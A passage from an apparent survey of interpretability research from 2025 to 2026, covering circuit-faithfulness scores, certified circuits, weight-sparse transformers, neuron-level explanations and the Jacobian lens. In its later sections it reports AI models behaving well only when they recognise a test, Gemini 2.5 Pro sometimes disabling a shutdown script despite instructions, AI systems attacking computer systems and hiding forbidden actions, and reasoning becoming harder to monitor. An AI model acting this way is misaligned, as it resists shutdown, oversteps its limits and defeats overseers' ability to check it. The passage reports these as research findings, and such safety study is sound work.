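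Q has the same weakness as the score it is used to judge. Geng and colleagues had to replace the activations outside a circuit to find out what it would answer, so Q also measures behaviour in a distorted context. They offer two reasons to trust Q. The known circuits in InterpBench matched between 97 and 100 percent of the models' answers. On the indirect-object task, the average match fell from 99 percent for the published circuit to 48 percent for versions with three-quarters of their edges exchanged.

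However, the published circuit for Python function descriptions matched only 34 percent, less than the average circuit from three of the four search methods. Either that circuit describes the model poorly or Q is an unfair measure of it, and the experiment can't show which. Geng and colleagues have shown that two reasonable tests often rank circuits differently, and that the surrounding signals affect the result. They note that a circuit with a higher Q may still not be the model's actual mechanism.

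### Guarantees against changes in the data

Two proposals from 2026 come with mathematical guarantees. In one of them, *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the dependence of circuits on the particular examples used to find them. They delete each example in the data set with a fixed probability, run an ordinary search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. With a threshold of 95 percent, they certify a component as part of the circuit if the share of runs that select it is clearly above 95 percent, and as outside the circuit if that share is clearly below 5 percent. They leave out the remaining components as undecided.

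These decisions hold for up to r changes to the data set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

In the image experiments, the threshold was 0.95 and the deletion probability 0.6, which gives 1.17 and rounds down to a guarantee against one change. A changed photograph is missing from 60 percent of the samples, so it can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points. A component with more than 95 percent of the votes therefore keeps a majority of more than 55 percent. Protection against 59 changes at the same threshold would require deleting 99 percent of the examples from each sample, which is practical only with a large data set.

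The method produced much smaller circuits when applied to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, certified circuits reached full accuracy with 12.9 percent of the model's edges, compared with 30 percent for ordinary circuits. On Greater-Than, the share was 1 percent for certified circuits and 4 percent for ordinary ones.

The results for images are more impressive but harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent on the crocodile photographs. The circuits also aren't faithful copies of the network if they succeed on photographs where it nearly always fails.

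The paper describes the undecided components as largely spurious. In the circuit for digital watches, the method kept neurons that responded to watch faces and left out many that responded to hands and wrists. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include those neurons, even though leaving them out may make a better watch detector.

The guarantee also applies only to what the search returns. If EAP scores an important edge at zero on every sample because its gradient is zero, the procedure will certify with high confidence that the edge is outside the circuit.

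### Valid uncertainty while testing continues

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* deals with the uncertainty in a score instead of the choice of components. Researchers often run some tests, look at the result and then decide whether to continue, but an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid only if they chose the number of tests in advance. If they check repeatedly and stop when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true score more than 5 percent of the time.

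The paper replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every test. With at least 95 percent probability, all these intervals contain the true average, so researchers may stop whenever they like. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version after n tests is the measured average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 · 0.05 / (π²n²)

Each δₙ is the chance of error allowed at step n, and these chances add up to 0.05 however long the testing continues. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.07, compared with 0.03 under the corresponding formula for a fixed number of tests. A more elaborate sequence that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about 0.005 in the experiments on GPT-2 small.

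Researchers can also concentrate on edits that seem likely to expose a failure. If an edit should make up 10 percent of the tests but makes up 40 percent, they give each of its results a weight of one quarter so that the average still reflects the intended mixture of edits. If they compare many circuits and report the best, they have to divide the permitted chance of error among all of them, which widens every confidence interval.

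On the indirect-object task, restoring 13 heads in a corrupted run recovered 97.2 percent of the clean behaviour, and 102 tests established that the true figure was at least 90 percent. Restoring three name mover heads recovered 96.4 percent, in 110 tests. These precise results don't show that three heads perform the task, because the stored activations of late heads already contain the results of earlier computation, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. The score is also capped at 1, so it hides any overshooting of the kind Miller and colleagues found.

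The choice of edits can affect a score far more than the remaining uncertainty does. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the most accurate simplified version agreed with the original in 99 percent of tests when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and in 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Both figures can be statistically sound. The paper offers a way to estimate a quantity reliably, but not a way to choose one that captures the mechanism.

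### Errors that more data cannot remove

With unlimited prompts, the interval around each score would shrink to zero, and edges near the cut-off would stop moving in and out of the circuit. Researchers could also report how a circuit does on each kind of sentence instead of giving an average that hides its failures. But the indirect-object circuit would still score differently depending on whether activations were replaced with zeros or with their averages, and the worse circuit could still score higher in many of Geng and colleagues' pairs. These errors come from the intervention, because replacing part of a network gives the rest a combination of inputs that it may never receive in an ordinary run.

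The unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 5) shows why this is hard to avoid. Researchers could add the source of b to the circuit, but that source has its own inputs, and including all of them would eventually bring in the whole model. They could instead leave b at its original value, but then an outside signal that carried part of the answer would help the circuit pass. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should record such supporting inputs separately from the main computation, but they leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

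For now, a ranking that holds under several kinds of replacement is better evidence than a very precise score under one. Agreement between scoring formulas is weaker evidence. Divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the worse circuit a better score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among the circuits that searches found on the four language-model tasks.

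## The return to neurons and the training of sparser models, 2025 and 2026

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders gave researchers smaller units than attention heads, but a circuit built from these units partly describes the autoencoder or transcoder rather than the model under study. By late 2025, some researchers were looking for small, readable units in language models themselves. A team at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. Other groups returned to the neurons of ordinary models and argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

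### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

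They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, at which the circuit typically gave the right token a probability of about 86 percent. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that a component reads or writes, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

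The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. The head then copies the second neuron's signal, whose sign determines which closing mark the model outputs. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the 9 edges are a sizeable share of their connections.

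Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the earlier text, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens and 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the team had not used those inputs to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

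On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, or dense, models with the same loss on Python code. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Making a model sparser also made it worse at predicting code, although widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

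The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they reversed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. The team picked the nodes by hand, so these tests show that the translation can work but don't measure how often it does.

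In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it used for comparison.

### Pruning can invent a circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment with models trained on simple stories. As in the original experiment, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Since training would not have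 taught the model the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The prompts used to search for circuits always had one male name and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it could not have been relying only on the second rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss returned a circuit that almost always failed when the genders matched.

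Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed when the rest of the model was removed. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the isolated circuit.

These results cast doubt on the search, not on sparse training. Gao and colleagues set excluded nodes to their average values. Drori set them to zero instead, because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The criticism does not affect the prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the unpruned model.

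### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers could find small circuits in dense models without retraining them or translating their activations. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had usually represented "neurons" by the MLP's output, a vector that mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden neurons instead. This change alone made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

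They closed the remaining gap with a different way of estimating each neuron's importance, called RelP. It replaces the curved parts of the calculation with straight lines that match the original run. Llama's MLPs, for example, use a function called SiLU:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

Here σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. When x is −2, σ(x) is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary gradient is −0.09, so multiplying it by x gives an estimated contribution of 0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the slope is 0.12 and the estimate is −0.24, which matches the output.

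RelP also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves both gradients. Without the halving, it would credit each factor in 3 · 4 = 12 with the full 12, for a total of 24. Like attribution patching, RelP then scores each neuron by multiplying a gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between two contrasting prompts, but it takes the gradient from the straightened model.

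This takes one backward pass, whereas the version of integrated gradients the team compared it with took ten. The team used the straightened model only to rank the neurons, and ran all the tests of the resulting circuits on the original model.

The main test was subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The team ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each type of sentence and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons kept almost all of the model's preference, and ablating it removed almost all of that preference. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be at least as large to perform as well.

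A short list of neurons still does not show how they work together. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80 percent of the behaviour.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment from the work on attribution graphs. Their search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing each group's activity altered the model's answer as expected, except for the group that represented the idea of a state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

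The agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is impressive, but the team knew which groups to look for and left more than 200 of the neurons out of the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The car and the dogs again

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped turn the field away from neurons and is now at Goodfire, made the boldest case for them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper withdrew *Zoom In*'s claim that its car-and-dog circuit was evidence for superposition. If the network had stored the car signal among dog neurons, later neurons should read that combination to recover the car. Cammarata reports that none of them do, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure expected from superposition.

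The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team ran new experiments, tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and have two matching sides, which can be true of both cars and dogs. The training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, so images optimised to excite these neurons tended to turn into dogs.

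The neuron for cats and cars got a new label too. The team now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines and that round shapes suppress it. The neuron also reportedly responds to flames and to jets of water from a fireboat, which a cat or car detector should not do. This is some evidence that the broad label wasn't just chosen to fit the known examples.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In a small network, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger one separate neurons responded to particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would instead expect unrelated things to share neurons when a network has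 too few of them.

高 reports that Cammarata ran a harsher version of this test, cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One had merged about ten curve detectors, and two covered several kinds of circle. This is evidence against the idea that crowding features into fewer neurons always mixes them arbitrarily. But in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features shared space only when they were usually absent from the input. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so a layer that detects rarer things would be a more demanding test.

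To learn why the original network was harder to interpret than the new one, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons through training. These neurons seemed to expand from detecting one thing to detecting related things, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

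Under both explanations, a finished neuron can respond to things that look unrelated, but the explanations differ on whether the grouping means anything. If features share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, the network could have grouped them in many other ways, and researchers learn little from the combination. If each response grew out of an earlier one, researchers can study the neuron directly. However, a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story about a finished neuron is weak evidence that its responses developed this way. The cases that Cammarata watched develop during training are much stronger evidence.

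### What counts as one job

Most recent language models use neurons that multiply two signals, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools.

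The 90 percent figure depends on several decisions about how to count. A neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes, and closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Weak activations also complicate the count. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata discusses most of these problems and treats the figure as a rough indication, included because early readers wanted a number. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in a few smaller samples, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

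Older results give researchers reason to be cautious about strong activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that in BERT, the examples that most strongly activated random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. Researchers therefore also need to show that the strong activations are the ones the model relies on, and that a description of them predicts something new.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

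In November, a team that included Cammarata tried to do both. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The team ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for example, would become 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the right token would fall by about 6 percent.

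They also traced which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- A model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 percent of the time. The alternatives were random passages, which makes this test fairly easy.
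- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

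inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that all the figures on sparsity came from one model. Its own study measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
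| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons their procedure kept from 8 percent to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent. The activity is sparse by either count, but a full explanation of one token in a large model could still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

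testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different objection, that explaining familiar text is not why researchers wanted interpretability. They hoped to anticipate new and harmful behaviour. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, on gibberish and on attempts to bypass safety training, and asking whether the description predicts more than one could guess by reading the prompt. The tests by Tigges and colleagues show that descriptions of single neurons can be accurate. They don't show that someone could combine thousands of these descriptions to predict a complicated decision.

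### What neurons write

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines their outputs. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of them doesn't mention the name "John", but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John".

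In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

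This evidence from outside Goodfire supports Cammarata's view, but it addresses a narrower question. A neuron that promotes "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of input has one function if we judge by its output, but two if we judge by its inputs. To explain why the model produced "John", a researcher still has to find out which kind of input activated the neuron.

Neurons can be useful even if researchers have not fully explained them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also found that using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

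### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even if every unit had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to interpret the connections between units. Some of these connections are interference weights, which are the main reason Anthropic's attribution graphs cover only one prompt each. For example, in a residual stream with two dimensions, a token might write (1, 0) to raise output P, which reads the direction (1, 0). If output Q reads the direction (0.6, 0.8), the token also raises Q by 0.6, even though connecting them serves no purpose.

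In August 2026, Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated the direct connections among all its tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million of these "virtual weights", all of which pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

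One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model should predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read the weights in order of size would start with a connection that can only worsen the model's predictions.

The study therefore scored weights in two other ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions:

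effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Var_p(a)

where a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and the variance gives each token a weight equal to its probability, p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of one token, its effectiveness on that prediction is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the token has a probability of one half, but only 0.0002 when the probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already ruled its token out. By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and the weight to "E" came second.

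Weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. One feature was active on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, suggesting that it tracked position. But position also reached the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions added up to a nearly constant amount.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But the remaining helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters. Some of the most effective weights were harmful, so pruning by effectiveness doesn't remove all the interference.

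These results are compatible with Cammarata's claim about neurons. A neuron could respond only to related things and still have large, useless connections, because its signals share the residual stream with those of many other neurons. The study used transcoder features and takes the older view that neurons tend to be polysemantic, but the problem it describes would arise with neurons too. Sparse models should have less of this problem, since a neuron that reads only a few channels of the stream cannot pick up signals from the others. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing each sparse model with the dense model it is bridged to, which might help identify the dense model's connections that are interference.

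## What the field now aims for, 2025 and 2026

The neuron studies of 2026 made some researchers more hopeful about explaining whole networks. By then, though, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal.

### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company hoped to develop a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, or has weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further and scan it again to see whether the training had worked. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet that a sophisticated brain scan would exist within five to ten years.

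Amodei called this a race because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Much of the optimism came from recent work on features and circuits, although Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which researchers had found a small fraction. Some practical evidence also came from an Anthropic experiment in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several "blue teams" worked out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools.

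### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda, who had reverse engineered the addition network and now led DeepMind's team, had become much less hopeful about explaining networks completely. In an introduction to an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse engineering networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

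Their main example came from Anthropic. On the company's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0 percent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team therefore subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. With the vector subtracted, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent.

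The experiment didn't require a circuit, and autoencoder features did no better than the simple steering vector. It is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but weaker evidence for the 8 percent figure, because steering only partly solved the problem and could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

DeepMind's team asks researchers to start with a "North Star", the real goal, and then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For instance, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to discover it. A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

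The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't say how accurate they had to be or how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often performed better.

It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, but was told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

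This approach changes which models researchers study. Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not consider toy models or GPT-2 small good default choices, because these models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. That rules out most of the models with well-studied circuits, unless a researcher can make a strong case for using one. The team says the new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considers the question unimportant.

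### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

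One reason is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also weakens the case for relying on simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough for DeepMind's researchers to explain the shutdown experiment because the confusion was visible there.

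Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into such investigations and is also developing ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

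Lindsey's team works somewhat differently from how DeepMind recommends. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and explores freely, and Lindsey finds measurable tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide during the research.

The shift at Anthropic is consistent with Amodei's goal for 2027, which was to detect problems rather than explain everything a model does. But investigating particular incidents falls far short of a routine scan that reliably finds most problems. Keeping up with models has also become harder, because they can now do more of their reasoning where only internal methods could detect it.

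### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that fits these priorities. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if those concepts never appear in its output.

The method measures how a small change in the residual stream, h, at one layer and token would change the final stream at that token and every later one. These slopes form a matrix called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer:

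J = average of ∂(final stream at the same or a later token) / ∂h

readout = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix that converts the final stream into logits. Averaging distinguishes a direction that raises a word's logit across contexts from one that does so in only a few. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "nine" by 2 in every context, while another raises it by 8 in one context out of 100 and has no effect in the others. Their averages are 2 and 0.08, so the lens associates the first direction with "nine" much more strongly.

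An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it were the last. This works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final predictions, so it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer. The Jacobian lens is meant to show those steps, though its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

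In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. Neither number appeared in the copied sentence. In the final layers, the lens showed the next piece of "crookedly".

To test whether these readouts affect what the model reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It chose soccer. Each word has its own direction in the stream, called a lens vector. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

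This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part made from 16 lens vectors and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps:

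| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item became one of the five likeliest words |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made from lens vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 0% |

The part made from lens vectors typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, but some advantage was still to be expected because these directions have strong average effects on words. The last row also shows that the remainder's small effect disappeared when it could no longer pass through the lens directions.

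Another experiment shows that the lens vectors do more than push the model to say a word. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens vector for "lightning" while it read the message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but did not say the word before then.

The lens gives less detail than a circuit. It replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, so it can show that "nine" is available to the model but not which neurons calculated it or which attention heads will use it. It also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. The lens could therefore miss a harmful plan that the model represents in some other form.

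Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method after finding that some token positions produce very noisy slopes that distort the average. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It showed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

### The case for complete explanations

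Other researchers still want to explain whole networks. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models at OpenAI, published a defence of ambitious interpretability in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. One of the better examples for that side comes from the sparse models, where researchers correctly predicted that a model would fail on long nested lists.

Cammarata argues instead that the goal seemed out of reach because researchers had misunderstood the networks. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study the original network directly, without a second network to untangle its neurons. They can then trace how data moves through the original and use large numbers of AI agents to test their explanations.

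Cammarata describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". That is encouraging, but correctly predicting the effects of many new edits across the whole network would be stronger evidence than a researcher's sense of understanding. Doing this for language models would be even harder.

The approach has attracted interest outside research. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

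Some critics object to how the pragmatic programme chooses its research. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers to name a practical benefit in advance steers them away from important discoveries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede this might be true and want part of the field to pursue basic science. But they think too many researchers already follow their curiosity, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether an open-ended project is making progress.

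*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet the results have to compete with those of easier methods that use only its inputs and outputs. Researchers then continue the projects that score well, which may not be the ones that explain the most. This is a risk for methods such as autoencoders, whose main strength is finding things nobody was looking for. DeepMind's programme partly avoids it by accepting a new, testable prediction as a proxy task, so a researcher can still succeed by explaining something.

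### Finding a problem and ruling one out

In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They examine uses such as editing knowledge, steering and monitoring, but say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. They propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims and recommend using interpretability alongside other safety methods.

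One classification lists the pragmatic and ambitious programmes among six research orientations. The other four are studying how models change during training, tracing the causes of their behaviour over time, asking models to explain themselves, and automating the research. A laboratory could support several at once, so much of the disagreement is about how to divide limited time and money.

The deeper disagreement is about what kind of assurance people need. Partial knowledge can be enough to find a problem. Lindsey's team didn't need a complete explanation of Sonnet 4.5 to discover that its perfect score was misleading. But if a model can reach the same harmful action by three internal routes and a monitor detects only one, an alarm is informative, but the model could still use the other two without triggering it. To rule out the action by examining the model's internals, researchers would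 have to account for every route, including ones they had not thought of.

That is the best argument for seeking a complete mechanism, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one in time. Elhage and colleagues at first missed some connections even in a two-layer transformer. A supposedly complete explanation would also have to hold on inputs nobody had tested, and researchers would have to rule out rival explanations that pass the same tests.

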